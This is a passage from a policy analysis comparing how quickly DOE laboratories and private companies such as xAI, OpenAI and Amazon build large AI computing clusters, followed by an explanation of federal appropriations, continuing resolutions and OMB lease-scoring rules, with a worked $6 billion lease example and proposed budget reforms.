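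Staff would have to respond faster. Answering most questions within three working days is good service for 2,000 researchers, but a stalled run on all of Frontier wastes more than 9,000 node-hours every hour. Automation can handle an ordinary node failure, but someone who understands both the model and the machine would have to be on call at night for network trouble, or for a run whose results suddenly got worse. Lockwood observes that DOE researchers advance by publishing papers and winning grants, while engineers in AI companies have to get products working. A laboratory would need to reward people for keeping one run going, even if they published nothing from it.

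Power would be the easiest requirement to meet on an existing machine. Frontier's hall can already supply the machine's 25 megawatts continuously, and 90 days of electricity would cost less than $4 million at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. A machine as large as the biggest private sites would need far more than the hall's 40 megawatts.

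## Private and government build times compared

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in a reported 122 days. Oak Ridge accepted Frontier 56 months after it asked for bids. The 56 months include 13 months of choosing a vendor and negotiating, while the 122 days exclude the time spent obtaining the chips. Counted from the start of site work, Oak Ridge took roughly eight times as long as xAI, but only about twice as long as companies that built AI data centres on empty land.

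### Four ways to time a build

Comparisons of build times use at least four intervals:

- Request for proposals to acceptance covers the whole purchase, from the day the buyer invites bids to the day it takes over a tested machine.
- Contract to acceptance leaves out the competition but includes any wait for chips that the vendor is still developing.
- Ground-breaking to first training job covers construction, power and installation. For a reused building, it starts when the conversion does.
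- First rack to first job covers only installation and early testing.

Companies rarely publish requests for proposals or acceptance dates for their clusters, so a direct comparison has to start from ground-breaking or the first rack. The laboratories did not open their machines with a training job, so the table uses the first published benchmark run instead. For El Capitan and Aurora, it uses the date the machine opened to its main users in place of the acceptance date.

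The end dates for most private sites are estimates. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets its roof, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Companies also define "operational" differently, so these dates could be off by a month or more. A dash marks an interval without reliable dates.

| System | Request to acceptance | Contract to acceptance | Ground-breaking to first job | First rack to first job | Cost | AI chips | Power (megawatts) |
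|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 56 months | 43 months | About 3 years | 10 months | Over $600 million | 37,632 | 24.6 |
| El Capitan | At least 80 months | At least 65 months | – | 16 months | About $600 million | 44,544 | 29.7 |
| Aurora | More than 9 years | 70 months | – | 2 to 3 years | Over $500 million | 63,744 | 38.7 |
| Colossus 1, first phase | – | – | 131 days | 19 days | $5.3 billion | 100,000 | 139 |
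| Colossus 2, first cluster | – | – | 233 days | – | $9.1 billion | 110,000 | 239 |
| Stargate Abilene, first building | – | – | 16 months | 3 months | $3.9 billion | About 50,000 | 103 |
| New Carlisle, first seven buildings | – | – | 16 months | – | $15.1 billion | About 500,000 | 398 |

Aurora's 70 months are counted from the revised contract of March 2019, and its time from first rack includes a long wait for Intel's chips. The costs are not fully comparable, because the laboratories' figures mostly cover the computers, while Epoch AI's also include land, buildings and electrical equipment. The power figures are measured use for the government machines but capacity for the private sites.

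Measured from ground-breaking, Frontier took about 8 times as long to build as Colossus 1 and about twice as long as Abilene. Measured from the first rack, it took about 16 times as long as Colossus 1 and about three times as long as Abilene.

Nvidia (2024) announced the 19-day figure, counting from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. Oak Ridge's 10 months ended with a run on 98 percent of Frontier's nodes, while xAI could start training on whatever GPUs were ready. Epoch AI estimates that about 25,000 were running on 11 August 2024, three weeks before all 100,000 were. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* calls the 19-day figure a little misleading because the whole project took 122 days.

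### Colossus in Memphis

xAI saved time by starting with a building and a supply of chips. The building was a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road on the site, to 24 April 2024, and the full 100,000 GPUs to 2 September, 131 days later. xAI also used GPUs that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies, according to Fortune (2024). The wait between ordering and receiving those chips is therefore missing from the 122 days, though a laboratory's contract-to-acceptance time would include it.

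The second 100,000 GPUs took longer than the first. xAI had them running by 17 February 2025, 168 days after it completed the first phase. In July 2025 it added about 30,000 newer B200 GPUs, which brought the site's power to 340 megawatts and its estimated cost to $12.9 billion.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, the company says it brought the first cluster of Colossus 2 online in 91 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the cluster's completion to about 19 October, 233 days later. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives six months from the purchase of the warehouse to 200 megawatts. SpaceX probably started its count well after work on the site began.

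By mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after the land clearing, Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 GPUs and 946 megawatts for computing equipment. By the end of November it had overtaken New Carlisle in power, and Epoch AI ranked it as the largest AI data centre in the world, with 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100 equivalents.

In September, SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). That total is in physical chips, and each chip at Colossus 2 is worth about 2.5 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's November figure therefore implies about 580,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, plus about 230,000 at Colossus 1. Unless SpaceXAI has many more GPUs elsewhere, it would have to start up more than 600,000 in December to meet its target. Even with the expansion Epoch AI projected for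 early 2027, the two sites would have only about 950,000.

### The turbine dispute

Electricity was harder to get quickly than GPUs. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates that Colossus 1 has 300 megawatts of grid power and about 198 megawatts of its own generation, while Colossus 2 has relied on about 1,300 megawatts generated on site. Epoch AI's records for Colossus 1 include a gas-turbine permit from July 2025, ten months after the first phase was complete, and an environmental group's appeal against the permit.

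For Colossus 2, the company put portable gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, because the grid could not supply enough power in time. According to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Mississippi had decided that portable equipment could run up to a year without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 and called the site an unpermitted power plant. By July state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. The plant could then generate about 1,775 megawatts, as much as some of the state's largest power stations. Neighbours still hear a constant drone despite a $7 million sound wall.

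The Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law, The Decoder reports. But in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit, arguing that shutting down Colossus 2's power supply would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Pentagon, which had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, backed that argument with a sworn statement that xAI's model Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work.

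The judge let the case go ahead, Stan (2026) reported on 1 November in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. By then, Colossus 2 had been running for about a year. The court confirmed that the NAACP had the right to sue under the relevant statute (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). It has not yet decided whether the turbines were legal.

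Musk said on 29 November that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the connection would supply almost another gigawatt. The turbines let the company start computing long before it had this connection, but SpaceX plans to spend $2.8 billion on turbines over three years, so it does not seem to regard them as a one-time fix.

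### Two sites on empty land

Stargate is a $500 billion data-centre programme led by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Its first site is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe puts up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and the first building was fully operational around 26 September.

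Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts from September 2024, when the walls began to go up, and gets 12 months for the first two buildings instead of 16 for the first. Cleanview had never measured a faster build of this kind. Thousands of people worked on it around the clock, and the site already had a substation, built in 2022, that could power both buildings.

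Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by 10 September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started operating around 1 November, 29 months after the land clearing. That would bring Abilene to about 400,000 GPUs and 824 megawatts, at a cost of $31.2 billion.

Amazon built the New Carlisle data center in Indiana for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to 9 February 2024 and the start of operations in seven buildings to about 23 June 2025, an estimate based on the age of the roofs. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running there, so the site took at most 20 months to reach that size. By October 2026 it had 18 buildings and had cost an estimated $39.3 billion.

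New Carlisle's first phase had almost four times the power of Abilene's first building but took about the same time to build. Amazon did this by constructing many buildings at once and cooling them with outside air, so it didn't need the chillers that Abilene did. With enough money and workers, a builder can apparently add a lot of capacity without taking much longer.

These sites are a better benchmark than Colossus for a federal project, unless the government also has a suitable empty factory. SpaceX states in its prospectus that the industry usually takes about two years to open a new 100-megawatt data centre. Oak Ridge spent 2019 to 2021 preparing a 40-megawatt hall, but had little reason to finish sooner because the GPUs were not ready.

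### Why companies build faster

Frontier's 56 months divide into three parts, each with different causes. Choosing a vendor and agreeing a contract took 13 months, waiting for the first hardware took 26, and installation and testing took 17.

Government laboratories would save the most time by buying chips that are already on the market. AMD was still developing Frontier's GPU during the 26-month wait, whereas xAI bought the H100, which Nvidia had been selling for more than a year. Argonne had done much the same with Polaris, and federal purchasing rules don't require laboratories to order unfinished chips.

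When the hardware is a finished product, build time is limited by the building and its power supply, and money can shorten that work. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on capital projects for its AI business in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The first-quarter spending alone was more than four times the combined price of the three exascale machines. The business made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, which its owners were willing to bear. In June 2026 SpaceX raised $75 billion from its share sale.

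Having one decision-maker also helped xAI. Musk controlled both xAI and Tesla, so he could move GPUs from one to the other without competitive bidding or a new order. A federal official would need legal authority, and probably the consent of Congress, to redirect equipment bought for another programme. The expert reviews of Frontier's bids protected DOE from a poor choice, but they also took up part of the 13 months before the contract.

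Companies also accept waste that a laboratory would find hard to defend. xAI first cooled Colossus 1 with air-cooled chillers, then replaced them with cooling towers. During this work, in the autumn of 2025, the site's estimated capacity fell by about a quarter for several weeks. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic, a competitor, use all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built less than two years earlier to train its own models. A company can earn money this way from a costly asset, but a laboratory that gave up its main machine so soon would have to explain to Congress why it had asked for one.

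Permits probably mattered more at Colossus 2 than at the other sites. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put its turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval. Federal agencies normally have to review a project's environmental effects before they approve it, so a government builder would be less free to install dozens of turbines first and defend them in court later. The Justice Department's support for xAI shows that an administration may want to relax such limits, but it would still have to win in court.

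The size of an order affects how soon a buyer gets its chips. Lockwood points to Nvidia's 2024 disclosure that four customers had supplied almost half of its revenue in one quarter, each buying more than DOE's computing programmes could. The problem has since grown. Morgan (2026) reports in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* that by July AMD and Nvidia had already sold everything they could make for the rest of 2026, and guesses that a single Microsoft order from AMD was worth $5 billion to $10 billion.

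### Priorities or ability

In a public response to FASST, a proposed DOE programme for AI in science, Lockwood argues that the laboratories are slow because of their priorities and could move as fast as xAI if they chose to. Oak Ridge took four years to go from Summit's hundreds of petaflops to Frontier's exaflop, while Microsoft made a similar step in less than two years.

Lockwood asks how much science researchers could have done if DOE had insisted on having Frontier by 2020. They would have had a smaller machine two years earlier, but it would have used older chips and would probably have missed the programme's main goal of reaching an exaflop.

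Lockwood also suggests that DOE could have started buying in 2020 and still taken delivery in 2022. By 2020 the vendors would have known much more about their chips, so the contract might have needed fewer changes. This seems the stronger suggestion, although HPE would have been ordering parts during the pandemic shortage. DOE would also have lost some of its influence over the design, and two laboratories could not have prepared their halls so far in advance.

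The word "priorities" covers several things a laboratory cannot change by itself. Its managers can order finished chips or shorten an acceptance test, but they cannot commit several billion dollars alone. Lockwood recommends avoiding the long reviews that come before one-off capital purchases, though that would take a decision in Washington. The evidence supports Lockwood's claim that laboratory staff have the technical ability to work faster, at least with a machine of Polaris's size, but no laboratory has yet tried to install 100,000 GPUs.

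Lockwood accepts that faster buying costs more for the same performance, and El Capitan's figures support this. Its budget works out to about $14 million per exaflop of 16-bit peak speed, compared with about $54 million for the first phase of Colossus 1. Epoch AI finds that computing hardware typically makes up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, so the Colossus hardware alone would have cost about $36 million per exaflop, more than twice as much as El Capitan. But a long purchase does not always secure such a low price. Frontier cost about $42 million per exaflop, partly because its chips were older.

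ServeTheHome's *US HPC and the DOGE Impact on Next-Gen Supercomputers*, from November 2024, makes a similar comparison using rough estimates, which suggest that DOE built its three exascale machines at about a sixth of xAI's speed and a third of the cost. It also defends DOE's spending on non-recurring engineering, which helped AMD become the main alternative to Nvidia and may have saved other buyers billions of dollars. AMD might have managed this without DOE, but Frontier and El Capitan gave it two very large customers and years of work on its software, and the price of the machines doesn't reflect these benefits.

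ServeTheHome argues that DOE should move faster because an accelerator is worth most on the day it goes into service. The government could have an advantage over companies, since it can use priority ratings and already owns suitable sites. But speed would be worth more to an AI developer than to a weapons laboratory, which can reasonably wait for a better price.

### Delays at private sites

Private projects also miss their dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when several sites would reach one gigawatt of total power, including cooling and other overheads. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates of the power for computing equipment, assuming total power is 1.3 times that amount.

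| Site | Forecast for one gigawatt | Probable date reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | By late March 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April to mid-June 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Not by the end of November 2026 | At least 6 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 | About 4 months |

These were mostly Epoch AI's own forecasts, so a miss does not always mean that a company broke a promise, though xAI itself had projected just 12 months for Colossus 2. Outsiders can also be wrong about what is already running. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Abilene from 0.6 to 0.3 gigawatts after a statement from Oracle, as its *OpenAI Stargate* explains.

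The largest sites may do better than the industry as a whole. SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, counted nearly 600 data-centre projects due to open in 2026, totalling more than 30 gigawatts. It now expects about 200 of them, totalling around 10 gigawatts, to open that year. Many of the others may never have been firm plans. A federal agency has to justify a project before receiving most of the money, so fewer speculative government projects get as far as a public opening date.

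Even firm plans can change after construction has started. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjoining 900-megawatt project. Crusoe found another customer for the site because demand was high. A government laboratory that prepared a hall for a cancelled supercomputer might have to wait years to find another use for it.

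In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico. A force majeure clause excuses a party from obligations that events outside its control prevent it from meeting. According to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026), Oracle, the main tenant, wants to be able to delay its payments if the site misses its 2028 opening date. The plan calls for 2.45 gigawatts from gas-powered fuel cells, and the developer has had trouble securing the gas supply. Oracle says that the project remains on schedule and that it does not intend to leave.

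Project Jupiter may still open on time, and if it doesn't, OpenAI can keep training models at Abilene. Companies also open their sites one building at a time. OpenAI had used Abilene's first building for more than a year by the time the last two were due to start, so the four-month delay affected only part of the capacity. Argonne's researchers had no comparable part of Aurora to use while Intel was late. A federal programme could reduce the damage from delays by ordering its cluster in stages, provided it had the money to keep buying.

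## Annual budgets, continuing resolutions and lease scoring

A company can order the next stage of a cluster as soon as its owners agree to pay for it, but a federal agency has to wait for Congress to grant its yearly budget authority. DOE has about $1.1 billion for its whole science computing programme in 2026, less than a fifth of the price of a $6 billion cluster. Long leases usually don't let an agency spread such a cost, because federal budget rules treat most of them much like purchases.

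### One dollar from request to payment

A federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. A laboratory usually tells its sponsoring office what it will need about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. The table tracks a laboratory's request for fiscal 2027 funding. The spring and autumn 2025 entries show the usual timing.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Laboratories and DOE offices draft their requests | Spring 2025 |
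| The White House budget office issues instructions | August 2025 |
| DOE submits its request, and the budget office revises it | Autumn 2025 |
| The president's request goes to Congress | 3 April 2026 |
| Congress passes a stopgap law | 1 September 2026 |
| The fiscal year begins | 1 October 2026 |
| A Senate committee releases its last five funding bills | 16 November 2026 |
| The stopgap expires | 11 December 2026 |
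| Regular appropriations | Probably February 2027 or later |

The White House budget office, OMB (2025), issued its instructions 14 months before the fiscal year began. The president's request came two months after the legal deadline, based on the date reported in *DOE budget request keeps aim on ‘Green New Scam’ and boosts minerals* (Tamborrino, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its 12 bills six weeks into the fiscal year.

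Once an appropriation becomes law, OMB releases the money to DOE, often in instalments. DOE then adds it to the laboratory's management and operating (M&O) contract, and the laboratory can commit it to a vendor. The laboratory withholds much of the payment until the machine passes acceptance. If the machine passed in spring 2028, the vendor would receive that money about three years after the laboratory first asked for it.

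Laboratories save some time by inviting bids before they have the money. When Oak Ridge issued the joint request for Frontier and El Capitan, no funding was available for any of the machines, according to Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale* (2018). The vendors bid anyway because they wanted DOE as a customer. A chip supplier that has already sold everything it can make has less reason to reserve chips for a buyer whose money may not come.

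### Why the money must come first

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit or spend money that Congress has not provided. So unless a law specifically allows it, an agency can't sign a $6 billion contract for a cluster when it has only $1 billion and count on future budgets for the rest. An official who knowingly breaks the act can go to prison for up to two years.

OMB also sets conditions that large purchases must meet before they can enter the president's budget. Its *Principles of Budgeting for Capital Asset Acquisitions* (2025) covers planning, costs, financing and risk. Under the full-funding rule, Congress should provide enough money for a whole project, or for a useful segment of it, before the agency commits any money to that project or segment. A segment is useful if it would work even if Congress never funded the rest.

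An AI cluster is easier to divide into useful segments than most projects because each building can start operating on its own, as at Abilene. An agency could ask Congress to fund one building at a time, but if Congress stopped after the first, the agency would have paid for land and a power connection sized for a much larger site.

Multi-year contracts face a similar limit. Under the general law, civilian agencies can sign contracts for up to five years, but they must have enough money to cover either the whole period or the first year plus the cost of cancelling. The M&O contractor's subcontracts do not fall directly under that law. But DOE's obligation to the contractor is limited to the money it has committed to the M&O contract, so a long subcontract normally depends on later appropriations.

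Congress usually lets DOE's science and weapons funding remain available until DOE spends it, while many other agencies have only a year to commit their funds. So when Intel delivered Aurora late, Argonne did not have to ask for the same money again.

### What a stopgap law allows

A continuing resolution funds agencies when Congress has not passed their regular appropriations. The current one holds them to their 2026 rate of operations and bars new programmes, as Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains. Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into the law. An agency that wants one normally asks OMB, which sends a list of requests to Congress, and Congress decides which to accept.

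The House cleared the current continuing resolution a month before the fiscal year began (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It covers 72 days, about a fifth of the year. At the 2026 rate, DOE's science computing programme would have roughly $220 million for that period. That is enough for salaries and electricity, but it might not cover a large payment on a new machine unless DOE had money left over from earlier years.

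The ban on new programmes matters most for the Department of Energy's (DOE's) AI plans. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* requests $1.2 billion for a new office in 2027, mainly to support AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Congress gave the office nothing in 2026, so it has no earlier funding rate to continue. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reports that the money would come from funds Congress had already appropriated for hydrogen projects. DOE can't repurpose those funds by itself. Unless Congress grants an exception, the plan has to wait for a regular appropriation.

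Projects already under way are less affected. The Discovery supercomputer at Oak Ridge and the Doudna supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory are due to enter their delivery phase in fiscal 2027. Both had funding in 2026, so work can continue. DOE asked for $490 million for Oak Ridge and Argonne's computing centres in 2027, $23 million less than they received in 2026, so the stopgap funds them at a slightly higher rate than DOE requested. By contrast, DOE wanted to raise spending on its planned High Performance Data Facility from $16 million to $32 million so it could seek approval of the design and baseline. That increase is on hold unless DOE can move money from elsewhere in its science budget.

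### Three late budgets

Congress did not pass regular appropriations for fiscal 2025. In March 2025, more than five months into the fiscal year, it extended stopgap funding to the end of September. DOE's science computing programme received $1.036 billion, about 10 percent less than the roughly $1.15 billion DOE had requested, though Congress might have refused the increase in a regular bill too. The extension also lacked the appropriations committees' usual detailed instructions, so DOE had more freedom to divide the money within each account.

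Congress did not pass a stopgap in time for fiscal 2026, so the government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, a record 43 days. NNSA sent about 1,400 of its federal employees home. Laboratory staff work for contractors, and most could keep working because DOE had already put money on their contracts. Oak Ridge announced Discovery in late October, during the shutdown. A funding lapse therefore tends to stop federal approvals before it stops the laboratories, though a long enough lapse would stop both.

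DOE's regular fiscal 2026 appropriation became law in January 2026, almost four months late, and raised the science computing budget to $1,116 million. The department had less than nine months left in the fiscal year to carry out its new plans.

Fiscal 2027 is following the same course. At the start of December 2026, neither chamber had finished the 12 funding bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The stopgap expires on 11 December, and without another law the government would have its third funding lapse of the year. Senator Mike Rounds of the Appropriations Committee expects an extension to February or March, and the White House has reportedly suggested 31 March. The White House's list of exceptions includes more money for defence, the Golden Dome missile shield and firefighting, so any request for AI computing would have to compete with those.

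### A documented effect on a purchase

Oak Ridge had planned to spend $80 million on its leadership computing centre in fiscal 2007 but received $77 million. The Department of Energy's *Exhibit 300* (2008), a business case for the centre, attributes the cut to the continuing resolution and to Congress's final allocations, but does not specify how much each contributed.

The damage was limited, as the centre had aimed to double its peak speed that year from 50 to 100 teraflops and reached 119. A project that already has funding can absorb a 4 percent cut fairly easily. The case is weak evidence about new AI clusters, which a stopgap could block completely. It also leaves out projects that officials never proposed because they expected late or flat budgets.

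### Six conditions for an operating lease

Until 1990, an agency could often sign a long lease and budget for only one year's rent at a time. Congress and the White House agreed a stricter scoring rule that year. OMB's *Budgetary Treatment of Lease-Purchases and Leases of Capital Assets* (2025), which is Appendix B of its Circular A-11, sets out the current version. A lease counts as an operating lease only if it meets all of these conditions:

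- The owner keeps the asset during the lease and does not transfer it to the government at or shortly after the end.
- The government has no option to buy the asset for less than its expected market value.
- The term is no more than 75 percent of the asset's economic life.
- The present value of the payments is no more than 90 percent of the asset's fair market value when the lease begins.
- The asset is for general use, rather than for a special government purpose or built to the government's own specification.
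- A private market for the asset exists.

If ownership passes to the government, the lease is a lease-purchase. Any other lease that fails a condition is a capital lease. The first four conditions were adapted from private accounting standards, according to a White House staff paper for a commission on capital budgeting. The rule covers equipment as well as buildings. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Personal Property Lease Handbook* (2021), for example, repeats the conditions.

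The present value of a payment is what it is worth today, given that money can earn interest until the payment is due. OMB tells agencies to calculate it using the interest rate on Treasury debt that lasts about as long as the lease. The calculation excludes running costs such as electricity, minor maintenance and insurance, which an owner would have to pay anyway.

Each kind of deal needs a different amount of budget authority at signing:

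| Arrangement | Budget authority needed at signing |
|---|---|
| Purchase | The full price |
| Lease-purchase or capital lease | The present value of all payments, with interest added year by year |
| Operating lease without a cancellation clause | All payments over the full term |
| Operating lease with a cancellation clause | The first year's payments plus the cost of cancelling |

An operating lease reduces the budget authority an agency needs at the start only if the government can cancel it cheaply. Without a cancellation clause, the agency needs almost as much at the start as it would to buy. If the lease can be canceled, the owner takes the risk that Congress will stop funding it and will probably charge for that risk through the rent or the cancellation fee.

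### A $6 billion cluster

Suppose a company buys a cluster for $6 billion and the accelerators will be worth using for five years. A four-year lease would cover 80 percent of the cluster's life, so it would exceed the 75 percent limit and count as a capital lease. A three-year lease would cover 60 percent and meet that condition.

The three-year lease must also meet the 90 percent limit, which is $5.4 billion here. With a Treasury rate of 4 percent and a payment at the end of each year, the highest payment allowed is:

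payment × (1 − 1.04⁻³) / 0.04 ≤ $5.4 billion

payment × 2.775 ≤ $5.4 billion

payment ≤ $1.946 billion.

The agency could pay up to about $1.95 billion a year, or $5.84 billion over the three years. If it paid at the start of each year, the limit would fall to about $1.87 billion a year.

The owner has to recover the rest by selling the three-year-old cluster or finding another tenant. It would need about $675 million to earn even a 4 percent return, and about $1.5 billion, a quarter of the original price, to earn 10 percent. This might be possible while accelerators are scarce. But the owner would lose money if newer chips had made the cluster unattractive by then, so a careful owner would want a higher rent than the rule allows.

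If the contract has a cancellation clause with a $500 million fee, the agency needs about $2.45 billion at signing. Without such a clause it needs the full $5.84 billion, even though the lease still counts as an operating lease.

A four-year capital lease would need more budget authority than a purchase because private owners pay more than the Treasury to borrow. If the owner charged 8 percent, the rent would be about $1.81 billion a year. OMB discounts those payments at the Treasury's 4 percent rate, which gives a present value of about $6.6 billion. The agency would need about $600 million more at signing than if it bought the cluster.

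An agency could try to improve the result by assuming a longer life. NNSA planned to run El Capitan for about six years, and a four-year lease on a six-year cluster would cover only 67 percent of its life. But OMB has to approve the assumptions, and would have good reason to question a six-year life for chips that AI companies replace much sooner. A renewal option doesn't help either, because OMB assumes the agency will use it. A three-year lease with a one-year renewal option counts as four years.

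The cluster's location may matter more than these calculations. OMB presumes that a project on government land serves a special government purpose, which would rule out an operating lease. The same cluster in a commercial data centre could qualify if it used standard equipment. A laboratory can offer land, power and security, but using its land makes it harder to spread the cost through an operating lease. Classified work creates a similar problem because the agency should normally pay for special security features at the start, separately from the rent.

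OMB reviews any capital-asset lease worth more than $50 million in total, as well as unusual financing arrangements. It wants to see proposals at the concept stage, and again if a later change could affect the scoring. DOE would therefore have to settle most of the financing before it knew exactly which chips it would get. The section on privately financed machines covers partnerships that try to avoid these limits.

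### How laboratories have used leases

DOE's science laboratories have leased large computers for at least two decades. Under a lease-to-own contract, a finance company or the vendor covers the purchase. The laboratory repays it in instalments from its operating budget and owns the machine at the end.

Oak Ridge signed a $261.4 million contract of this kind in February 2005, according to the Department of Energy business case. It covered several systems and ran to December 2013. The price was fixed, and the laboratory paid only if the machines met their performance goals. From 2007 to 2009 the centre budgeted between $20 million and $41 million a year for acquisitions, so no single year had to cover the whole contract.

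For the 2018 exascale purchase, Nextgov reports that Oak Ridge again planned a lease-to-own deal with an outside finance company. Livermore planned to pay directly but kept the right to lease part of its machine if Congress did not provide the money in time. DOE's 2027 request still includes system leases among the costs of the computing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley.

*Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, the Department of Energy's budget request for the programme that pays for these centres, lists only $5 million of capital equipment for 2027 and no major items, even though two large supercomputers are due to start being delivered that year. The department budgets for them as part of running the centres, so they do not appear as separate capital purchases.

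This is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the lease rules, because a lease-to-own contract transfers ownership. If DOE signed one, it would count as a lease-purchase, and DOE would need the present value of all the payments at the start. The laboratory's contractor probably signs the lease instead, and DOE commits only each year's money to the laboratory. That might not work for a much larger cluster, because OMB now asks agencies to submit contracts that require a contractor to acquire assets worth more than $50 million, and it tells them to consult it when a contractor acquires an asset mainly to serve the government.

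The centres' budgets also limit what they can lease. Paying off a $600 million machine over four years at 4 percent interest would cost about $165 million a year, or 60 percent of Oak Ridge's 2026 computing budget. A $6 billion cluster on the same terms would cost $1.65 billion a year, six times that budget.

### DOE's computing budget and Amazon's

The table gives the main Department of Energy (DOE) budget lines that pay for large computers. The Livermore figures come from DOE's *Laboratory Tables* (2026), and the department-wide total comes from its *Budget in Brief*.

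| Budget line ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science computing programme | 1,036 | 1,116 | 1,104 |
| Oak Ridge computing centre (included above) | 260 | 275 | 265 |
| Argonne computing centre (included above) | 215 | 238 | 225 |
| Weapons computing at Livermore | 297 | 238 | 233 |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Whole department | 49,940 | 49,100 | 53,910 |

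In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to spend about $200 billion that year on capital projects, including warehouses and other equipment as well as data centres. That is about four times DOE's entire 2026 budget and nearly 180 times its science computing budget, about 30 percent of which pays for research rather than machines and networks. Amazon's planned spending averages about $550 million a day, more than the Oak Ridge and Argonne computing centres together receive in a year.

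The $1.2 billion for the new AI office would more than double DOE's science computing funding. Zhang notes that it is not counted in the department's total because Congress appropriated it earlier for another purpose. DOE plans to use it to run the new machines, improve laboratory infrastructure and fund some quantum computing work. Even if DOE spent all of it on rent, it would not cover the first year of the three-year lease in the example.

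Congress has also funded some AI work through laws outside the annual appropriations process. The 2025 tax and spending law gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and NNSA another $115 million, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. Such funding avoids the limits of a continuing resolution, but these amounts were tiny compared with the cost of a frontier-scale cluster.

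### The case for the controls

The main argument for up-front scoring is that it shows Congress the full price before an agency signs the lease. If the agency had to report only the first year's rent, a $6 billion cluster could appear to cost $2 billion. Later Congresses would have to keep paying or lose the use of a machine the government had already spent billions on.

Leasing also costs more. In the four-year example, an owner charging 8 percent would collect about $630 million more in total than the Treasury would pay on the same terms at 4 percent. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary Treatment of Leases and Public/Private Ventures* (2003) examines the same problem in military housing and in property leased out by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Private financing is worth its extra cost if the owner takes a real risk, such as the chips losing their value early. If the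 government promises to cover that risk, it gets little in return for the higher interest.

These are good reasons to score a long commitment in full. But the rules also charge the full cost of a machine that will be used for five years to one year's budget, where it competes with salaries and research grants that last only that year. They can lead an agency to choose a short lease that costs more per year of use than a purchase. Congress also often passes budgets late, and the resulting delay doesn't prevent bad purchases, because a continuing resolution blocks new projects regardless of their merit.

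### Proposed reforms

A revolving fund would pay for a cluster up front and then collect fees from the agencies that used it. In 2018 the White House proposed a $10 billion revolving fund for federal buildings, which agencies would have repaid over 15 years. A computing fund would need much faster repayment. To recover $6 billion over five years, it would have to collect $1.2 billion a year before interest, more than DOE's entire science computing budget. The fund could spread out agencies' payments, but they would still need appropriations to pay their fees.

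The government already allows lower lease scoring in a limited case. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal offices, needs budget authority for only one year's rent at a time on operating leases paid from its Federal Buildings Fund. OMB allows this because the fund insures itself. If one agency leaves an office building, GSA can usually find another federal tenant. A computing fund with one large AI project as its main customer would lack that protection.

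A more extensive reform would be to adopt a capital budget. States with capital budgets normally borrow for long-lived investments and charge the repayments to their operating budgets, according to a government glossary reproduced by Budget Counsel (2016). Doing this for a cluster would spread its cost over the years it is used. But it would also give officials a reason to describe ordinary spending as investment, and a 20-year loan would make no sense for chips that last five years.

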